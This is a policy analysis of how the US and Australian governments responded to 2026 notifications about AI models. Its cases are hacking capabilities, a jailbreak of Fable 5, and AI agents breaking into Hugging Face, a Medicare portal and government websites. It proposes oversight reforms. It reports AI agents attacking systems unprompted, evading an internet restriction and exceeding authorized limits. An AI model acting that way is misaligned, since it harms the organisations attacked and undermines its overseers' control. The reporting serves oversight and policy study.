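Between April and September 2026, governments learned of two models with exceptional hacking abilities, a way to bypass another model's safeguards, and a series of break-ins by AI agents. Journalists and the companies have documented seven of these cases well enough to compare when the developer knew, when a government knew, and what officials did next. The main recipient of the information was the Australian government in one case and the United States government in the other six. The United States government had contracts with both developers involved in those six cases.

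### Mythos and the government's own access

Anthropic told American officials about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview before it gave the model to any outside company in April. The NSA and NASA later began using it. But when Anthropic wanted to give more organizations access, the White House objected, according to Westword. Officials may have objected because they worried about hackers, or because they liked having a tool that few others had.

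By early May the White House was preparing to check the most powerful models before their release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes this as a sharp turn for a president who had set out on his first day to free AI from government constraints. Under one draft, the Pentagon would have led safety tests of AI systems used by federal, state and local governments, so the largest customer would have done the testing for all the others. A source told Axios that this draft predated Mythos (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026), so it wasn't simply a response to Anthropic's warning.

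An unnamed US official said early reviews of AI models were partly meant to let the intelligence agencies study and exploit the tools before Russia and China knew what they could do. The remark appears in Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report, so it deserves some caution. If the remark was reported accurately, at least one person involved saw a capability report partly as an early look at a product the government could use.

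In May, Australia's Department of Home Affairs responded to the same news by advising agencies that they did "not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should fix long-neglected basic security instead, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. In terms of the threshold example, this advice keeps *u*, the value of an agency's own use, small.

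### Who suspended Claude Fable 5, and why

In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. On June 12, the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying.

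A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). These controls restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad and can also stop a company from sharing it with foreigners inside the United States.

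The letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites earlier reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department. Anthropic complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem (The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access*, 2026). It didn't deny that the bypass worked, but said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

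The warning that prompted the government to act therefore came from other companies, not from the developer. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, apparently without objecting to the launch. Amazon was not a neutral informant, since it sells AI services and had agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. But companies that compete with a developer, or build on its models, may find faults that the developer and government testers have missed.

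On June 26 the department let about 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure regain access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Reporting to the government was one of the conditions for returning to the market. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on releases of future models, and "to inform the US government of any malicious activity" (The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

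Lutnick also wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Less than a month earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that it created no requirement for government approval.

The Commerce Department had little to lose from the restrictions, because some of its offices had already removed Anthropic's products. Parts of the NSA were using Mythos 5 and lost access to it. This fits the idea that agencies restrict a model more readily when they don't depend on it. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is another possible explanation. Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the restrictions followed the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk.

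OpenAI's treatment that month suggests the quarrel doesn't fully explain the government's actions. The company was on good terms with the Pentagon, yet it delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing wasn't a bad idea but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

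Friendlier relations may explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, but so may timing. OpenAI could still postpone a launch, while Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public.

### Break-ins during training and tests

In mid-July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and told the public the next day.

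By July 23 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, had received a briefing on the incident and was "monitoring the situation," a White House official told Reuters (CNA, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). There is no public evidence that the government issued an order to OpenAI or that any federal agency reduced its use of the company's products.

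Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency. A developer may discover such a breach only when it reviews old test records, so the gap between April and July doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the news. The Pentagon was already moving its classified work off Claude when Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, so its purchases don't show how it reacted.

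In early August, Meta became the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

OpenAI revealed in September that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. The government was both a customer and one of the targets, which should have given officials a reason to be strict even if they cared only about their own systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI told the agencies before it told the public. The Associated Press reported that the company paused the training of its latest models within hours of the disclosure, but no agency is known to have ordered the pause or canceled a purchase.

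### The Medicare portal

The best record of what happens inside a government after a notification comes from Australia. On November 23, at a senator's request, the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of emails and texts about an OpenAI agent that had broken into a public health portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges the messages in a timeline.

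The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States), it entered the Medicare statistics portal and took public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and test runs. On September 1 Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and didn't mention it (HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*). The company reported the breach on September 10 by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and found the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, and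 the prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to report an incident it had already recorded, and the government took another nine to inform its most senior officials. The second delay occurred because the email went to an inbox for routine tips, and staff treated it as one until they had checked the facts. The delay had nothing to do with protecting a supplier, though someone who knew only its length might have suspected that it did.

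In some messages, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Marles then told the public that the impact was "relatively minor." He also said that the agent's contacts with three other websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the released papers indicate that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute. Marles may not have known this at the time. Still, a government whose own website has failed can have a reason to play down an incident even if it buys nothing from the developer.

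On October 6, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon admitted the company should have told those affected much sooner. When an opposition member asked whether staff had used AI to write the September email, he said he didn't think so but would check. The Guardian then reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, though people had reviewed and sent it (Qubit, *Napi abszurd*, 2026).

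OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said his government would introduce such a law in 2027 and create a regulator that could test models and fine companies. He had accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, one of which suggests considering an offense of "failure to prevent" certain misconduct. The government didn't publish the review's findings, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks such incidents. Services Australia helped carry out the review, although its own handling of the email was part of the incident.

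Australian agencies may be OpenAI customers, but news coverage contains little information about what they buy from the company. OpenAI and the Australian government may also be forming a partnership. When OpenAI apologized for the Medicare hack in September, it promised an Australian task force to guard against further attacks (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

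### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI told the White House in August that it planned to delay Astra, and warned the public about the model on August 7. It confirmed the model's Critical rating on September 1 and began giving the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

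Twenty-seven days passed between the August announcement and the first release, slightly less than the maximum review period under Executive Order 14409. Federal testers may have had the model for some of that time. No government is known to have asked for a longer delay.

UK AISI also tested Astra before its release. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these results on September 28, almost four weeks after the rollout began. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but customers who signed up in the first weeks could not have considered them.

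### The cases side by side

The fourth column lists only the ties of the government that was the main recipient of the news. "None reported" in the last column means that no change has become public, though changes may have happened privately.

| Case | Developer knew | Government learned | Ties | Response | Effect on the government's purchases or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking skills | Early 2026 | Briefing before the April launch | US contract in dispute; testing agreement | Objection to wider access; plans for reviews | NSA and NASA began using it |
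| Fable 5 jailbreak | By June 12 | Warnings from other companies | Same | Export directive, lifted June 30 | Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 |
| Hugging Face attack | July 20 | Briefing by July 23 | US contracts; testing agreement | Monitoring; Senate inquiry in September | None reported |
| Anthropic's three breaches | By July 30 | By July 30 | US contract being wound down; testing agreement | No specific measure reported | Pentagon was already leaving Claude |
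| Medicare portal | By August 12 | Email on September 10 | No Australian purchases reported; company task force | Review, hearing, planned law and regulator | None reported |
| Probing of US government sites | By September | By September | US contracts; testing agreement | No order reported | None reported |
| Astra at Critical level | Suspected by August 7; confirmed September 1 | August, from OpenAI | US contracts; testing agreement | No order reported | None reported |

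The American government was quicker to restrict models over possible misuse by people than over actions the models had already taken on their own. In the spring and summer of 2026, it objected to wider access to Mythos, shut off Fable 5 and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. It isn't known to have restricted any model after the break-ins.

The threshold example predicts the opposite, that a self-interested customer should worry more about an unreliable model than about a powerful one. The example did predict that customers would prefer limits on other people's access, and all three American restraints imposed such limits. But the Fable 5 order also took a model away from the NSA.

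The law may explain the difference better. Export controls let officials decide who may have a technology, and they worked well for addressing the fear that foreign spies would misuse a model. They are less suited to controlling how a company trains and tests its own agents, though an order barring its foreign employees from access to the technology could disrupt that work.

### Restraints that governments imposed and pauses that companies chose

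Most of the stopping in 2026 was the companies' own doing.

| When | What stopped | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Spring | Wider access to Mythos | White House objected |
| June 12 to July 1 | All use of Fable 5 and most use of Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, though Anthropic extended it to all customers |
| June | Full launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request |
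| August | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | OpenAI |
| August | Training of its latest models for deployment, for two weeks | OpenAI |
| Until August 28 | Its largest planned training run | OpenAI |
| August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training, the latter for several weeks | Anthropic |
| By September | Release of a Muse model | Meta |
| September | Training and most other tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI |
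| September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |

News reports differ on what caused OpenAI's late September pause. The Associated Press linked it to the probing of government websites, while the Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, pointed to an agent that got past an internet restriction during training on September 20. Soon afterwards, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

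These pauses were costly and often came faster than any agency could have acted. They may also have made government action seem less necessary. But a company decides when its own pause ends. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards, and it didn't have to convince anyone else. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, Anthropic had to satisfy an official before it could bring the model back.

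A company may also pause voluntarily to avoid a government order, an investigation or the loss of a contract. Other companies had seen from Anthropic's experience in June what such an order involved. OpenAI has not cited avoiding these consequences as a reason in anything it has published.

### The framework, the inquiries and the accord

On August 4, White House staff met the developers to discuss the new framework for testing models before release. Three sources told Axios that officials had decided not to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), which left even American allies unsure how it would work. According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, could see the details. Nolan reported that critics feared the government was quietly deciding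 who would get a head start in AI.

SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) connected the meeting with the recent incidents. But Trump's June order had given officials 60 days, until August 1, to write the framework. They would have finished it at about that time even without any attacks by agents, so the framework is weak evidence that the government was responding to the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc," according to Tucker.

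The government may also have very little to keep secret. A columnist for Semafor objected that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines, but suspected that the government hadn't worked out much of a test yet.

An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have caused it, though it may have changed what investigators asked. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry in September in direct response to the attack.

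On September 29, days after OpenAI disclosed the probing of government websites, Trump signed the voluntary accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called it "morally binding," but no court can enforce it.

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined. Clayton oversees agencies that the president has told to adopt the most advanced models without delay. He can compare what many of them know about a dangerous model, but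 he is also responsible for how well they use it.

By warning Anthropic about late reports, the force soon took a stricter position on reporting than the accord did. A government that uses the models has little reason not to demand prompt reports, because it can learn more without giving anything up.

### Buyers compared with everyone else

No federal agency that uses the models is known to have canceled an order or demanded fixes after the summer's break-ins. In February, the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from defense contractors over two limits on the use of Claude. But as far as outsiders can tell, it kept OpenAI on its classified networks after OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

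That comparison makes the Pentagon seem more concerned with whether its suppliers obey it than with how their models behave, but it is not conclusive. The models on classified networks are not the experimental agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a demand for fixes would probably appear only in contract documents that no outsider has seen.

Bodies with less stake in the models mostly investigated and published what they found. The Australian parliament questioned an OpenAI executive under public scrutiny, and one senator's request produced a timeline showing that both the company and the government had delayed. Hawley and the Federal Trade Commission could ask for similar records in the United States. None of these bodies stopped a model, and none had a quick way to do so.

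They aren't all clearly non-buyers either, because staff in Congress and at the commission may be using the products they are investigating, through the General Services Administration's cheap offers. More inquiries seem likely in 2027 because Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. In *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*, Novak expects them to start investigations once they take their seats in January. If they do, the change of party will explain the new investigations better than any change in purchasing.

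The closest comparison is between the United States, which was a large customer of OpenAI, and Australia, which, as far as is known, was not. OpenAI agents targeted government websites in both countries in the same summer, and both incidents became public in September. The United States signed a voluntary accord, while Australia promised a law with penalties.

But the countries differ in too many other ways. The agent in Australia obtained non-public data, and OpenAI offended the Australian government by reporting late. That government had already clashed with OpenAI and Anthropic over copyright. It was also regulating foreign companies, while the US government regards the same companies as a national asset.

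Meta is a rough comparison within the United States because it was neither one of the four developers with 2025 defense contracts nor one of the suppliers that the Pentagon approved for classified networks in May. If contracts made the government lenient, one would expect it to treat Meta's breach more harshly than OpenAI's. No specific measure against Meta has come to light, which counts slightly against the idea that contracts explain the government's inaction. The evidence is weak because Meta's breach attracted less attention and its technology chief is a reserve officer in the Army.

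### Other reasons for doing little

Officials may have lacked the legal power to act. This is a good explanation for Australia, where it wasn't clear whether the breach had broken any law, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (McGuirk, 2026). It is a weaker explanation for the United States, because the Fable 5 order shows that officials could stop a model when they wanted to. They may still have found no statute that suited an accident in a company's own tests.

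Lack of time can't explain why officials placed no conditions on later training. More than two months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the September accord, and the Commerce Department had acted against Fable 5 within days of its launch. Officials did have little time in some cases, and they could not have prevented the attack itself, which was over before OpenAI knew about it.

The administration's existing policy may be enough to explain its response. It opposed heavy regulation of AI before it signed the defense contracts, and the break-ins didn't change its position. After the incidents, Cybersecurity Dive quoted a defender of the policy who conceded that AI carries "substantial risks" but said the administration didn't want "the bureaucrats to define this space." Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, made the opposite argument in October.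 According to Qubit, he argued that markets reward speed and capability, and that even the industry's leaders can't slow down by themselves.

Finally, some of the response may be secret. The NSA tests models against a classified benchmark, and even the letter that shut down Fable 5 didn't describe the danger. Officials could have made OpenAI change its training methods in July without telling anyone. A secret response could protect the public, but it couldn't reassure Congress or warn other companies whose systems had the same weaknesses.

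### Why seven cases can't settle the question

These explanations are harder to separate because the United States was a customer of the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, in all six American cases. The same administration also handled every case, so its policy never varied.

The contrast with Australia is too weak to support a conclusion, because chance alone would often produce it. Suppose two of the seven cases led a government to impose or promise binding rules: the Fable 5 order and Australia's planned law. If those two outcomes were spread randomly across the seven cases, Australia, the only case without a known customer tie, would have one of them two times in seven, or about 29 percent of the time.

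The cases are also less independent than the calculation requires. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed its old records after the Hugging Face attack, and each new disclosure made the next one harder to ignore. Australia's response may therefore have been strict partly because its case came late in the series.

These cases do show that selling to the government doesn't guarantee a developer protection, since the government held back models from both of its suppliers in June. They also show that buying from a developer doesn't make a government a reliable enforcer, because nobody has yet found an American purchase that changed after a break-in. The evidence needed to conclude more is mostly in government files, especially those on what the NSA and the Pentagon asked OpenAI to fix between July and September.

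## Rules that would separate the recipient from the buyer

Governments could guard against a customer's conflict of interest without proving that it has ever softened their response to a safety report. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without anyone having to show that the judge would have ruled unfairly. Most proposals would either have someone other than the buyer decide how to respond to a report or make it harder for the buyer to do nothing without anyone noticing. A Senate bill from September 2026 would instead use the government's purchases to make developers report.

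### A gap in procurement law

Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for U.S. federal purchasing, already covers contractors' organizational conflicts of interest. A company has such a conflict if its other business could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. For example, a firm that sells radars normally shouldn't compare radars for the government. Contracting officers must look for these conflicts before they award a contract and deal with the serious ones, although the head of an agency can waive the rules.

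Subpart 9.5 does not apply the same test to the agency itself. An agency that uses a developer's model and also receives its safety reports has much the same problem as the radar firm, because its judgment of the product affects its own work. No general federal rule appears to require such an agency to pass the report to someone else, or even to disclose that it is a customer. The nearest rules cover other situations. Ethics laws deal with officials' personal interests. The Administrative Procedure Act bars officials who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it, but only in formal proceedings that resemble a trial, which do not include reading a safety report.

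Even the rules for contractors may not have applied to the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the four developers, because other transaction agreements fall outside the regulation. Under an ordinary contract, an official would have had to ask whether a company could be objective in forecasting the risks of its own models. Under these agreements, the department could choose whether to include such a check. The Senate's defense authorization bill for 2027 has a section headed "Other transaction authority reporting," according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). If that section requires fuller reports on these agreements, Congress could at least see which offices depend on which developers.

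A matching rule could require an agency, before it decides what to do about a notification, to record what it buys from the developer and which of its staff use the product. If the ties were substantial, a second body would have to agree to the decision. This would cost little, but it would help only if the government had one with enough expertise and no similar ties.

### A recipient that buys nothing

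The most direct remedy is to send the reports to a body that neither buys nor uses the models. In the threshold example, this removes *u*, the value of the agency's own use, and lowers the threshold for restricting a model from 2.5 percent to the neutral 1 percent.

Congress made a similar split in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safety role, but critics later accused it, too, of being close to the industry. Such a split ends the dual mandate, but it doesn't stop companies from lobbying the new regulator or reduce the regulator's reliance on their expertise.

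A government can also separate the roles inside one department. The Pentagon has an office for operational testing whose director can report findings directly to the defense secretary without approval from the officials who buy the weapons. The director also reports to Congress every year, and a major weapon normally can't go into full production until its operational tests are complete. No AI developer's reports now go to a recipient this separate from the buyer. But the department recently cut the testing office by half, so the arrangement protects the public only as long as the department's leaders are willing to fund it.

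The three bills lawmakers were discussing in early December would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Commerce has less use for a hacking tool than an intelligence agency does, but it promotes American business, and its testing center already works with the government's central purchasing agency. A commission outside any department would be more separate from the buyers, but it would take longer to set up and would have to compete for the few people who can test frontier models.

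A separate recipient would also lack the knowledge that customers gain from using a model every day. It would rarely hear about a failure on a classified network unless the law required the agency running that network to report it. It therefore needs reports from the government's users as well as from the developers, and some of its staff need security clearances. It also needs legal powers. California's emergency office has few ties to the developers, but nobody can suspend a model based on the reports it receives.

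Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators, and they expect a regulator to operate in many countries, with a license from each. That might make it less dependent on any one government that is also a developer's customer. But it would still have to please the governments that license it, and a large country could threaten to revoke a regulator's license for finding fault with a model the country favors.

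### Outside assessors and their sponsors

Another option is to put an independent assessor between the developer and the deciding agency. Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department choose assessors from the federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit or university-run organizations that do long-term research for the government. Her candidates include a center run by the nonprofit MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They would check the standards that the NSA now both writes and applies under Executive Order 14409. Agencies whose staff have security clearances would still make the final decision.

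This would prevent developers from having financial influence over whoever checks their work. The centers' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so unlike commercial auditors, the centers don't depend on fees from developers. Liu concludes that they have no stake in whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. She admits that another layer of review takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

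The main objection to the plan is that all four centers, though independent of the developers, depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which is a customer of the developers. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that center would be checking the judgment of the agency that pays for its work. Federal rules require such centers to be objective and free of organizational conflicts of interest. But the sponsor reviews at least every five years whether it still needs the center, and a center that repeatedly embarrassed its sponsor might reasonably worry about the next review.

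The proposal would still have some value, because an engineer at Lincoln Laboratory could find a flaw in the NSA's tests regardless of who paid her salary. The centers would be less reliable if the NSA understood the danger but preferred not to act. Choosing at least one assessor with a different sponsor would help. The Energy Department's national laboratories are centers of the same type, though some also use the developers' models in their research.

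Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The federally funded centers largely address his concern about clearances, but it is harder to know whether they have enough people who understand frontier models.

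### More readers for the same report

Laffont and Tirole's model suggests a cheaper remedy than a new agency. If leniency depends on secrecy, the government can send copies of each report to people outside the agency that received it. An official who wants to ignore a warning then has to consider that someone else has read it.

Congress is the obvious second recipient, but the choice of committee matters. Members of the armed services committees have clearances and control over the Pentagon's plans, but they also write the bills that authorize its programs and may have supported the purchase that a report calls into question. Sending a copy to a committee with no part in defense purchasing would be a better check, though with a somewhat greater risk of leaks. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee from January, wants to revive its investigations subcommittee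 and examine "contracts and other financial support awarded to private companies," according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could do that without a new law, but he would need to know which reports to ask for.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, could check whether officials handled a report properly. They can read internal emails, which are the best evidence of why an agency did nothing. But the defense secretary can block an investigation that touches on intelligence or military plans, as long as he gives Congress his reasons. Inspectors general are also a weaker check because they can easily lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025.

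Committees and inspectors cannot follow up reports that never reach them, so some lawmakers want to protect the people who know about those reports. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation for disclosing security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

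That bill would help an engineer who thinks her company has hidden a danger, but it seems less useful to an official who thinks her agency has ignored one. An older law protects most federal employees who expose wrongdoing, but separate rules cover NSA staff. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, a bill about autonomous weapons that would give Pentagon personnel confidential and anonymous ways to report safety concerns about AI.

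Published summaries would reach the most readers, and California will publish an anonymized one every year from 2027. But there are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it describes. It might be better for the government to publish how many reports it received, how long it took to answer each one, and how many led to a demand for changes, since those figures would describe its own conduct and wouldn't help an attacker.

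Publication of the Australian documents on the Medicare breach revealed the government's nine-day delay as well as OpenAI's longer one. But the documents came out because a senator asked for them more than two months after the breach became public, too late to speed up the response. They still allowed people to assign blame and could improve the handling of the next report.

### A duty to act or explain

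An agency can read a report, share copies of it and still do nothing. A fixed trigger would require the agency to act on certain findings within a set time or explain in writing why it hadn't.

American transport safety already works partly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't regulate anyone. The secretary of transportation has 90 days to answer the board's recommendations in writing and must give reasons for any refusal. The recipients in October's NIST guidance on runaway AI agents have no comparable duty to reply.

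The threshold example can show the effect. Let *r* be what it costs the agency to defend a decision not to act, in staff time and possible embarrassment. The agency then restricts the model when

*pL* > *d* + *u* − *r*

With a *u* of 150 and no duty to explain, the threshold is 2.5 percent. Adding a duty with an *r* of 50 lowers it to 2 percent, and an *r* of 150 lowers it to 1 percent. The duty therefore works best when someone demanding reads the explanation. If the agency can file the same paragraph every time without complaint, *r* is close to zero.

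Triggers have other weaknesses. An agency that applies the trigger itself can avoid having to explain its decision by finding that a model falls just short. A trigger that is too sensitive would produce so many explanations that nobody would read them. And a rule that requires reasons only when an agency does nothing would encourage it to impose restrictions. An agency that can restrict a model for everyone else and keep it for itself should have to justify restrictions as well.

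Two House bills come close to this design. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent more of them. The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases but could not regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. It resembles the transport board, but the article doesn't mention any duty to respond to its recommendations. Without such a duty, an agency could ignore them as easily as it can ignore a developer's report.

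The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, sets firmer deadlines. Developers would have to give the NSA access to certain models before releasing them or after changing them substantially. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check them for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

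The deadline protects companies from an agency that delays a review, but it doesn't protect the public, because an agency that preferred to do nothing could let the time run out. The bill would also let an agency that gathers intelligence with such models block a release. That would fix the weakness of the present voluntary system, in which the NSA can't block a release, but it would also make the agency's conflict of interest matter more.

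### Longer waits and sold shares

Cooling-off periods deal with a different interest, the official's own job prospects. American law lets officials take a job with a developer as soon as they leave government. A stricter rule could make anyone who has handled a developer's safety reports wait two years before working for that developer in any role.

In the earlier example, an official who hoped leniency would help her get a job (a *k* of 50) waited until the risk reached 1.5 percent. If a two-year wait halves the value of that job to her, her threshold falls to 1.25 percent. The wait also weakens the good incentive to impress employers by being tough. An official with that incentive (a *k* of −50) acted at 0.5 percent and would now act at 0.75 percent. Longer waits thus reduce the effect of ambition in both directions, which is attractive if nobody knows which direction is more common, and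 the studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers have conflicting results on that question.

Long waiting periods would make recruitment harder. A tester in her thirties who couldn't work for any leading developer for two years after leaving CAISI would give up a good part of her career, and the center already struggles to keep staff. Paying people during the waiting period would help, at some expense to a center with a $10 million budget. Limiting long waits to the officials who decide what to do with the reports would be more sensible, since other people can do those officials' jobs. The Senate's defense bill has a section on post-government employment limits for certain senior officers and civilians, but it isn't clear from the heading whether the limits would become stricter.

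Requiring officials to sell their shares in developers has fewer drawbacks. Officials who must sell to comply with ethics rules can usually defer the tax on their gains. Anthropic's listing in November makes its shares easier to sell, once any limits on sales by early shareholders expire. Congress could require everyone who decides on safety notifications to sell their shares in developers, with no exemption for small holdings.

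None of these measures would affect *u*, the department's own interest in keeping its software.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) accept that the buyer will receive safety reports and want it to use its position. They introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on September 29. The 18-page bill attracted little notice until *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described it on October 8.

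Senate bill S. 5601 would cover companies that have or are seeking Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). So the bill would include a software firm that builds its military product on someone else's model.

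The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. Contractors would have to describe how they vet their staff, who has access to the model weights, and how they prevent theft and tampering. They would also have to report break-ins, sabotage, and any case in which a model had evaded its safeguards, acted without a prompt, or behaved in some other "concerning" way. They would submit all this when they bid for a contract and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

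Urgent reports would have separate deadlines. A contractor would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a serious weakness in a model or worrying conduct after finding that the problem was material. The secretary would have seven days after receiving a report of a national security incident to tell the armed services committees of both houses, so Congress could learn of a theft within ten days of its discovery.

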